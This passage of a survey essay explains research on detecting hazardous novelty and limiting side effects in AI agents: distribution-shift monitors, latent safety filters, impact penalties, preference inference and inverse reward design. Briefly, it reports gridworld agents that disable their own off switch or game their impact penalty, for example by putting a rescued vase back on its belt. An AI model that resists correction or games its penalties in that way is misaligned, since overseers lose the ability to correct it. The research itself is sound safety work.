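They apply this to CartPole, a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The controller observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, but not gravity, the length of the pole, the strength of its own push or any other sideways force on the cart. The loss is 1 when the pole tips past 12 degrees or the cart goes out of bounds, and 0 otherwise. The controller simulates both pushes and picks the one with the better predicted result.

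Boult and colleagues built a near-optimal controller for balancing a pole in the ordinary world, then ran it in altered worlds without letting it adapt. They measured dissimilarity by the error in predicting the next observation, which grew as they changed the strength of the controller's push or added a sideways force. The controller kept the pole up just as well under moderate changes to the push, to gravity or to the pole's length, even though it was simulating the wrong physics. A sideways force, however, reduced its performance. This is probably because the controller only has to choose which direction to push. With the wrong value for gravity, it miscalculates how fast the pole will fall but still pushes the correct way, whereas a steady force to the right can change which direction is correct.

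An alarm based on prediction error would therefore go off for changes that the controller could safely ignore. Regret distinguishes these from changes that matter, but only because someone has specified the loss function. If the cart's owner also cared about motor wear, a change in gravity that required more pushes might matter, even though the physics and the prediction errors would be the same.

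An agent with both the right physics and the right loss can predict regret before it meets a novelty. For example, anyone with CartPole's equations can work out in advance that a sideways force stronger than the controller's push will topple the pole. For such an agent, Boult and colleagues are too pessimistic when they remark that the risk of an unknown item becomes known only once the item does, which would mean that regret can only be calculated afterwards. In the bouquet case, the robot has the physics but lacks the loss, so the regret isn't apparent until the couple come home.

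Similar false alarms occur in ordinary data analysis, where harm can mean only lost accuracy. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms about changed data should distinguish harmful changes from benign ones by their effect on a model's performance. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how well detectors do this without seeing the correct answers for the new data. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, classifies rows of a table without separate training for each task. The researchers used 14 datasets whose later data differed from the original data, and called a change harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points.

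On a dataset of adult incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the change, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm almost every time. One detector, which compares the old and new data directly, caught at least 91% of the altered batches in six of the seven harmful cases, but it also raised false alarms on almost every batch in five of the seven benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues' method briefly retrains the last stage of the network to contradict its predictions on the new data while staying correct on labelled familiar examples, which is easier when the new data are unlike the familiar ones. Of the detectors tested, this method best balanced catching harmful changes against avoiding false alarms. It raised no alarms on the income data, but it raised false alarms at least 92% of the time on hospital readmission data, where accuracy had also improved.

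No monitor that sees only a model's inputs, without labels, can perfectly detect losses of accuracy. Suppose a loan model misjudges only self-employed applicants. The bank opens a branch near a university and its applicants become much younger, but the share who are self-employed and the model's error rate among them stay the same. The model's overall accuracy is therefore unchanged. A monitor that responds to any change in the inputs will still raise an alarm, because without labels it cannot locate the model's mistakes. Even when harm means only a loss of accuracy, detecting it requires information that the inputs do not contain.

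### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent

In the bouquet case, the same physical outcome could have either of two values. A world model can create the opposite problem by mapping a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system of this kind with two quantities, x₁ and x₂. The latent contains only x₁. For example, x₁ could represent the position of a pan and x₂ its excess heat, which grows faster the more there is. In a simple version, the pan is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero. Suppose the robot does nothing and x₁ stays at 0. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows as 0.01eᵗ, h falls below zero shortly after t = 4.6.

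The latent stays 0 in both cases. The world model predicts it perfectly, so a check for prediction errors would find none. Any monitor that uses only latents and actions receives identical inputs from the safe pan and the dangerous one. A better monitor therefore cannot help, and the designers would have to change what the encoder keeps.

This failure is unavoidable only under fairly special conditions: the latent contains no trace of the hidden quantity, the quantity grows without limit, and its effect on safety is also unlimited. If the heat died away by itself, or the damage levelled off, designers could keep a safety margin. The margin has to cover the world model's errors and also what Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian call the fiber defect, which is how far true safety can fall among the states that share a latent. When they trained encoders on the CartPole system, the fiber defect,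 unlike the prediction error, indicated which latents gave a useful guarantee.

### How much caution a latent forces on a filter

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and an exact safety function, which designers of a real robot may not have. In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues replace it with a quantity counted from recorded transitions. Each transition consists of a situation, an action and a label for whether a hazard followed. A latent is a list of continuous numbers, so two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same one. The researchers therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells.

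A filter that makes one decision per cell has to treat everything in it alike. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. It gives a lower limit on false alarms, and the proof is short. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe transitions there. It therefore refuses at least this share of the safe transitions:

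overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

Refusing exactly those cells achieves the limit, so no filter of this type can be less cautious without accepting a recorded hazard.

The overlap depends on values as well as the latent. Suppose a household robot has recorded 110 transitions in three cells. Both hazards in cell B are scuffs on a skirting board, and the household later decides it does not mind scuffs.

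| Cell | Safe, hazardous at first | Safe, hazardous once scuffs are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 0 | 60, 0 |
| B | 30, 2 | 32, 0 |
| C | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
| Overlap | 40/100 = 40% | 10/102, about 10% |

While the household objects to scuffs, a filter that accepts no hazard has to refuse everything in cells B and C, including 40 of the 100 safe transitions. Once the household accepts scuffs, the filter has to refuse only cell C, even though the robot's camera, latent and predictions haven't changed. If the household had instead kept objecting to scuffs and also begun to object to one of the 60 events in cell A, every cell would have contained a hazard and the overlap would have been 100%.

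The household may also tolerate some misses. Two of the 32 transitions in cell B, about 6%, were originally hazards. By the pausing rule, the robot should refuse that cell only if a pause is less than about 6% as bad as a scuff. Designers cannot tell from the latent alone how much caution is excessive.

### Calibration and the maze experiment

The filters that Mootz and colleagues ran in the maze judge each proposed action instead of making one decision per cell. Each filter has a classifier that gives the action a danger score, and the filter refuses the action if its score reaches a threshold. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses known hazards to limit the rate of misses. The designer scores n known hazards and chooses a tolerated miss rate δ. The threshold is the k-th lowest of the scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

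If a new hazard comes from the same source as the known ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. In the maze study, n was 598 and δ was 2%. Since 599 × 0.02 = 11.98, the threshold was the 11th lowest score, which guaranteed a miss rate of at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

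This guarantee holds for any latent and even for a poor classifier, which would usually meet it by refusing more safe actions. But it is an average over hazards like those in the calibration set, so the filter on the ordinary world model could meet its overall target and still miss many of the hazards caused by the block. The guarantee does not apply to new types of hazard, which a detector of dangerous novelties is supposed to catch. It also requires labelled hazards before the robot starts work, at least 49 for a tolerated miss rate of 2%.

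The table compares the three filters at several values of δ. The overlap figures use 100 clusters of latents and nine groups of actions.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused at δ = 0.2% | At δ = 2% | At δ = 20% | Runs stopped short of a reachable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 96–97% | 67% | 30% | 4% | 61% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 68% |
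| A separate encoder, trained on the labels alone | 44–46% | 28% | 16% | 4% | 22% |

The separate encoder has by far the lowest overlap, and its filter blocks the fewest safe actions unless the designer tolerates missing one hazard in five. With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the separate encoder's filter, it reached the same share of goals and contacts fell to 7%. The other two filters reduced contacts further, to 4% and about 1%, largely by stopping the ball.

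The overlap predicts the actual refusal rate poorly. On the ordinary latent, the overlap was about 97%, but the trained classifier refused only 30% of safe actions because it could separate cases within a cell and was allowed to miss some hazards. The overlap also shrinks with smaller cells, and using 200 clusters instead of 100 reduced it to about 85% on the ordinary latent and 37% on the separate encoder's latent. It is therefore more useful for comparing latents at the same resolution than for measuring any one of them.

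More surprisingly, a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions at δ = 2%, against 16% for the separate encoder. The exact positions contained all the relevant information, so the labels probably helped the encoder arrange that information in a form that the classifier could use more easily.

The experiment used random actions for calibration, and the guarantee does not extend to the actions a planner would choose. The researchers trained every encoder and classifier on labels that ignored contact during the pushes, then evaluated them on labels that counted it as a hazard. The separate encoder still did best, so it kept its advantage under at least a small change in the definition of harm.

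A system may not need many labels if its hazards have something simple in common. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tests this in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from recorded runs. A filter used 200 labels to learn which runs the program should imitate. Each label stated only whether a whole run had exceeded its safety budget. The program then behaved safely in 11 of 15 tasks, although 29% of the runs the filter kept were unsafe. Labels that stated how far each run had exceeded the budget did not improve the results. The paper attributes the success with so few labels to a handful of features that clearly separated safe states from unsafe ones in these tasks. A wedding bouquet in the bin has no obvious feature of that kind in common with a broken glass or a wet carpet.

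## Irreversibility and lost options in thought experiments and simulations

A household cannot get back a broken glass or a bouquet that has gone out with the rubbish, but a wet carpet will dry. Irreversibility is therefore a natural candidate for a warning sign that works without much knowledge of what people want. A robot could in principle work out from its world model alone whether anyone can undo a change. In the expected-loss formula, this depends on the predictions P and not on the loss function ℓ.

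Most experiments on this idea date from 2018 to 2020 and used very small simulated worlds. They show little about what current systems can do, but the problems they uncovered do not depend on the size of the world.

### Why reversibility limits the loss

Suppose people can undo an outcome with inconvenience u, and nothing else bad happens before they do. Then the loss L from that outcome is at most u, whatever they care about, because anyone who minded the outcome more than the inconvenience would undo it. If u is smaller than c, the inconvenience of pausing, then pL cannot exceed c, and the pausing rule lets the agent carry on without knowing L. For example, a robot can move an unfamiliar ornament along a shelf without asking first if a person could move it back in ten seconds but would need a minute to answer the robot's question.

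An irreversible change has no such limit, so L could be anything. A test for irreversibility would therefore separate the novelties the agent can safely ignore from those that might matter. The argument assumes that the owner notices the change and that somebody can compare u with c.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a related reason for preserving options in *Conservative Agency*. They treat agent design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose a little time, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward won't repair the damage. Spilt paint likewise interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers meant to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals may therefore stay able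 to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

### Two measures of lost options

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from the agent's task reward:

reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The simplest choice of d depends only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

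Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss, over all states x that the world could be in, in how easily the agent can still reach x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a world without chance events, R(s; x) = γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps needed and γ is a number such as 0.99. If γ is 1, then R is 1 when the agent can ever reach x and 0 when it cannot. The maximum in the formula means that only losses count.

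A robot has to cross a room from the window to the door, with a vase in the way. There are four states, since the robot is at the window or the door and the vase is intact or broken. If the robot stays where it is, it can still reach all four. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. With γ = 1, the penalty is then (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If it walks round the vase, it can still reach all four states, so the penalty is 0.

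Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and his co-authors propose, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Each is a reward function that the agent does not actually pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the goals' units do not matter, multiplies the quotient by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from its reward. The following values for the robot and the vase are invented.

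| Auxiliary goal | Attainable if the robot does nothing | Attainable after it breaks the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Close the window | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Make a mosaic from the pieces | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | | 1.3 |

The scaled penalty is 1.3/2.5 = 0.52. With λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the robot loses about 0.35 in reward. If reaching the door earns a reward of 1, the robot should go round the vase as long as the detour reduces its reward by less than 0.35.

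Breaking the vase made a mosaic easier to make, and the robot is penalized for that gain. Turner and his co-authors count gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not discourage it from resisting correction.

### Boxes, sushi and vases

Krakovna and her co-authors compared these measures in three gridworlds, simulated grids on which the agent moves one square at a time.

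In one simulation, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal square. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can still move it later. The agent cannot restore the original layout after either push, because it ends up on the far side of the box, so the simple measure penalised both pushes equally and the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalised the corner push more, because it puts more states out of reach, and with either measure the agent pushed the box sideways.

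In another, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent has an unrelated errand. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so when the penalty compared the present with the starting state, in which the sushi was uneaten, the agent took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

In the last example, a vase on a belt is about to fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, so the agent can reduce its penalty for departing from the baseline by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays intact in the baseline too.

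The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Box kept out of the corner | Sushi left alone | Rescued vase left in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| World in which the agent never acted | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Doing nothing at the latest step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Mostly no" means there were some exceptions. For example, relative reachability passed when γ was 1 and only losses counted, because with those settings taking a vase off a belt incurs no penalty for the agent to cancel.

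These successes depended in part on how the researchers chose β. For each measure in each world, they tried eight settings of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. The formula for relative reachability contains no information about values, but choosing β this way supplies some.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random reward to every state. Their agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five tests, but one that learned without a model disabled the off switch. The original form of relative reachability failed on the off switch and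 the vase, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used a stepwise baseline and also counted gains. Their agent's advantage therefore probably came from those two choices and not from replacing states with goals.

More interestingly, as few as five random goals were enough. If the goals had been unrelated, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number before finding one like "leave the crate alone". It seems that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

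Doing nothing is sometimes a poor baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna et al. note that if the default is a crash, the agent has no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car. Designers could use a safer default, such as following the road, but choosing one requires knowing what is safe.

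In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go shopping. At the next step, the baseline includes the open door and any burglar or gust of wind that comes through it, so the robot is penalised for closing the door.

### One arbitrary goal in a larger world

Neither measure was practical in large worlds at first. Relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states, and according to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder set of tests, both measures needed more research before they could be used in large, changing environments.

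SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and small disturbances can spread far. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns do not affect its reward, but the benchmark counts damage to them as a side effect.

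*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation here with a single auxiliary goal, not chosen for its meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different positions, and 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty in place. A comparison agent used the same standard learning method without a penalty.

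| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells in a static world | About 75% | About the same |

They also tried penalising every cell that differed from its starting value. In the static worlds, this limited side effects about as well as attainable utility preservation, or better, but the agent earned less reward. In worlds where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

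This is good evidence that a penalty can protect something its designers never specified. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable reward for a wide range of goals, so the damage can be detected using almost any one of them. But the patterns that count as valuable in SafeLife are also fragile and hard to rebuild, so a measure of lost options should detect their destruction. A world with valuable things that are easy to replace, or fragile things that nobody wants, would have been a harder test. The weight of the penalty also mattered, and when it was too high the agent stopped moving.

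*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on this method but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers and adjusts the weight of the penalty after observed losses. This version therefore uses information about values explicitly.

### The bucket of water

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a thought experiment against the idea that reversibility is a plain physical fact. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The quickest way across is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

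Whether the robot could undo emptying the bucket into the pool depends on what people care about. If they care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salts, restoring them will take difficult chemistry. If they care about the original molecules, nobody can undo it. The bucket might hold ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died.

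Relative reachability gives different penalties for the same kick, depending on how its designers describe the world. Suppose they record only whether the bucket is full or empty. After the kick the robot can still reach both states, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0. If they also record the salts, there are three states: full with the original mixture, full of pool water, and empty. The kick puts the original mixture out of reach, so the penalty is 1/3.

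Forbidding the robot ever to kick the bucket, as a precaution, would be too strict, because the robot sometimes has to kick it, for instance to reach a child drowning on the other side. Applied generally, the rule would forbid any action that causes a large and permanent loss under some possible loss function. That covers every action, since even a footstep rearranges dust that somebody could have treasured.

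Turner replied that attainable utility preservation was never about literal reversibility. He argued that kicking the bucket would disturb the agent's ability to pursue most goals, so a reasonably farsighted agent would walk around it, which carries no risk in this case. Armstrong accepted this for the bucket as described, but not for cases where kicking it is harmless and useful, or even necessary.

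Another reply is that the measure might track economic value without information about anyone's preferences. Most goals that involve a bucket of water can be achieved just as well with a refilled one. For goals that need the special mixture, the loss is roughly the cost of mixing it again, so an expensive mixture gets a larger penalty than a cheap one. This works fairly well for the factory's bucket, but it fails for the bath water, which is useless for nearly every purpose and irreplaceable to one person.

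The robot could instead consider what will happen to the water later. If the bucket is going to a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong, kicking it has an enormous physical effect. A rule against predictably redirecting large amounts of energy would then protect the reactor's bucket and ignore an ordinary one. The rule would again fail for the bath water, because losing it has no large physical effect.

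A physically large effect can also be unimportant. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example in which an AI system works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, this effect is far larger than the death of every human being.

The designers could settle the matter in advance by leaving salts out of the robot's description of the world, but they would then be deciding that nobody's concern about salts will count.

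Armstrong and Krakovna ended up agreeing that such measures need some human preferences but not all of them. Only preferences distinguish the widow's bucket from an ordinary one, but people with very different values can still agree about what counts as a large effect. Naiff and Goel illustrate this with Gandhi and Hitler, who would have agreed that invading Poland was momentous but not about whether it was good. They suggest treating an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for any person. This way of combining people's views is conservative, and could become too conservative in a large population because somebody will object to almost any act.

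In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said it was "probably not possible" to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She suggested including preferences in the description of the world or in the weights on the options the agent should preserve. She was unsure whether learning these preferences would be easier than learning human values in general, though she thought a separate penalty might be easier for people to interpret.

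Lindner and colleagues also conclude that existing measures need some notion of how good or bad an effect is. They add that the problem may get worse as agents get better at prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small movement now can lead to very different conditions later. If an agent could predict those consequences, it would count everything it did as having large effects. It would then either do nothing or need a penalty so weak that it no longer prevented harm. We want a robot to avoid deliberately steering a hurricane into a city, but we don't want it to avoid every action that stirs the air, and that distinction depends partly on what people care about.

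All of this supports the information claim over the full-model claim, because a label on the bucket would protect the bath water, just as an instruction would have saved the bouquet.

### Harms that pass and changes that last

Using irreversibility to detect hazards produces false alarms and also misses harms that leave no lasting change. Suppose a robot grips someone's arm painfully for ten seconds and lets go without leaving a bruise. Every state that was reachable before the grip is still reachable during it, because the robot can let go at any moment. With γ = 1, relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of 0. With γ = 0.99 and one step needed to let go, the penalty is at most about 0.01, no more than the robot could incur by stepping one square out of its way.

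Designers could try to fix this by including people's memories in the description of the world. The pain would then have a permanent effect, since the robot could never return to a state in which the person does not remember it. But wishing her good morning would have a permanent effect for the same reason. Random auxiliary goals are no better at picking out the pain, because they are as likely to reward it as to penalize it. An auxiliary goal of keeping her comfortable would work, but it contains information about human values.

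Turner's gridworld with the pacing person does not test this kind of case. The person disappears from the grid when the agent bumps into them, so the simulated injury is permanent by design.

Penalizing irreversibility also causes false alarms for permanent changes that nobody minds or that people want. Krakovna and her co-authors compare breaking a vase while crossing a room with breaking eggs for an omelette. Suppose each has a penalty d of 0.5, the short cut through the vase gains the robot 1 unit of reward, and the omelette is worth 50. Any penalty weight β between 2 and 100 then leads the robot to avoid the vase and make the omelette, since β × 0.5 is more than 1 and less than 50. The range is this wide only because the designers had already given the omelette a large reward.

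The penalty causes more trouble when people want a change they forgot to mention. In one simulation in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a toy train stops unless it gets a fresh battery every ten steps. A person wants a robot to go to a door and the train to keep running, but the robot is rewarded only for reaching the door. Using up a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability penalised it. A simpler penalty on any departure from the starting state did too, and under either penalty the robot let the train run down.

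The simulations do not measure how often irreversible changes are harmless, or harmful ones reversible, in ordinary life, because the researchers built each world around one particular trap. A system that treated irreversible changes as hazards would probably raise constant false alarms in a kitchen, since cooking consists largely of such changes. Designers can reduce false alarms by marking some actions in advance as harmless or forbidden, as they can with a software agent's tools, but each mark adds information about values.

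### Preferences in the arrangement of a room

A robot may be able to infer some of that information from the state of the room, because people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking round it on purpose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a spotless carpet, from which a robot can infer that it should not walk on it either.

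Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that each crossing had a 50% chance of breaking the vase if she did not care about it and a 2% chance if she did. The chance that the vase would still be intact is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, if she does not care, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if she does. An intact vase is therefore more than 800 times as likely if she cares about it.

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It considers many reward functions that Alice might have had, each with parameters θ, and works out how likely each one is to have led to the state s₀ that the robot finds on arrival:

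p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ).

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have ended in s₀, assuming that Alice usually, but not always, chose actions that served her well. The algorithm picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely, with some allowance for prior assumptions. The robot then combines this inferred reward with the one its designers wrote.

In the simulations, the robot walked around the vase and avoided stepping on a moving toy train. When it was instead penalized for any departure from the starting state, it broke the train immediately to stop the train's position from changing. When the robot found apples in a basket beside some trees, it picked more apples, although its designers had given it no reward. In the battery test, one battery was gone and the train was running, so the robot put in the other battery. Its reasoning was not quite right, because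 it also inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around. The starting state fits that explanation as well as it fits a wish to keep the train going.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She never had to avoid it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. Both penalties on change protected the vase in this test. Shah and his co-authors could correct this failure by leaving the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

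This way of getting information about values takes little human effort, because nobody has to label or explain anything. But the researchers still gave the algorithm the exact dynamics of each world and a list of features to consider, such as the number of broken vases, which already narrows down what might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of this help by having networks learn the features and simulate people's actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their system could reproduce a particular skill given a single state from someone performing it.

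The approach suggests a way to handle two of the harder cases in the debate. People usually throw dead flowers away, so a dried bouquet kept on display for years is evidence that someone wants it. People also don't usually pay to keep things they don't value at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so the robot would have similar evidence about a frozen brain. The robot could infer that both objects matter without understanding marriage or personhood.

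The inference is weaker for things that people value but did not bring about. Shah and his co-authors mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite human activity. The inference is also weaker for anything that has only just arrived. A robot can learn from the fact that a vase has survived for years in a busy room, but it has no such history to learn from when a visitor's baby has been on the rug for one minute.

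## Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe

A robot could avoid the baby on the rug because nothing like it has been there before, without knowing how much people care about babies. An agent that avoided everything unfamiliar would never have to judge whether a particular novelty was hazardous. The same policy would protect the bouquet and the frozen brain, as long as the agent noticed that they were unfamiliar.

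Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe works for an idealised agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that plans pessimistically and avoids causing any unprecedented event in a chosen class, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like. The designers do not have to define "bad", because avoiding unprecedented events includes avoiding unprecedented disasters. The agent can also perform at least as well as a mentor. However, the paper gives no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, and practical versions have to settle what counts as unfamiliar and what the agent should do instead.

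### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an example in which a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function with a weight for each type of terrain, and it works well when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot is then used somewhere with lava. Alice never considered lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that followed the function literally might drive straight into the lava.

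In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wanted. It considers many possible true reward functions, each a list of weights w on features such as the number of grass squares crossed. It assumes that Alice tends to write functions that produce good behaviour in the places where she tests them. If her real aims were w, the probability that she would write the function w̃ is

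P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ on the training maps, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w, given the function she wrote. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight makes no difference. Functions that penalise, ignore or reward lava therefore fit the evidence equally well, and the robot keeps them all.

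The robot then has to plan with this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it draw a sample of the remaining reward functions and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. Maximising the average reward would have ignored the uncertainty, because that is the same as planning with the average weights. Picking the worst function separately for each step worked much better than picking one for the whole route, probably because a single sampled function that penalised lava was then enough to keep the robot away from it.

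"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a gridworld whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and the paper reported how often the robot entered a lava square. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava, but taking the reward literally did not. A harder version had no lava indicator and instead gave the robot 50 numbers describing each square. A robot using inverse reward design still avoided the lava if Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain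 behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of the raw numbers, which made both the reward and the uncertainty about it harder to infer.

Lava was the only new terrain on these maps, so the experiment could not show what the robot would do about a harmless one. A short calculation can. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, that a detour costs 2, and that the sampled weights for an unseen terrain run from −5 to +5. The worst cases are:

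- across the new terrain: 10 − 5 = 5
- round it: 10 − 2 = 8

The robot goes around the lava. If the new terrain is blue paving instead, the training maps provide just as little evidence about its weight, so both lines stay the same and the robot makes a pointless detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

Making the robot less cautious does not help it tell lava from paving. With the average weight of 0, the direct route is worth 10 and the robot crosses both. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar switch in a gridworld with one tile of unknown reward. When the agent planned on the average reward, it valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going round it at 5.2, so it crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of crossing fell to 2.7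 and it went round. If the detour was still worth 5.2, the switch would come at slightly more than one standard deviation. Somebody has to choose how many standard deviations to subtract, and that number plays much the same role as the ratio c/L in the pausing rule.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to human driving instead of a written reward. A person drove a simulated ground robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area that had grass but no mud. A standard learning method left the weight for mud at zero, which ranked mud above grass. The paper's method compared 64 possible reward functions and gave mud the lowest weight of the three terrains because mud was the most uncertain. Ellis and colleagues ran each method five times in three test scenarios.

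| Method | Time in mud, scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Path length, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 17% | 90% | 267 |
| Cautious | 21% | 0% | 0% | 436 |
| Cautious, with a prior preference among terrains | 6% | 0% | 0% | 431 |

Caution kept the robot out of the mud in two scenarios, although its route in one of them was more than 60% longer. The prior preference in the last row is information about values, and it cut the robot's time in mud by about 70% in the first scenario. A stricter caution setting would have given both grass and mud the lowest possible weight, so the robot would not have distinguished between them. The results also depend on the assumption that mud is bad for the robot. If the mud had been harmless, the robot would still have taken the same detours.

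### Uncertainty about what will happen

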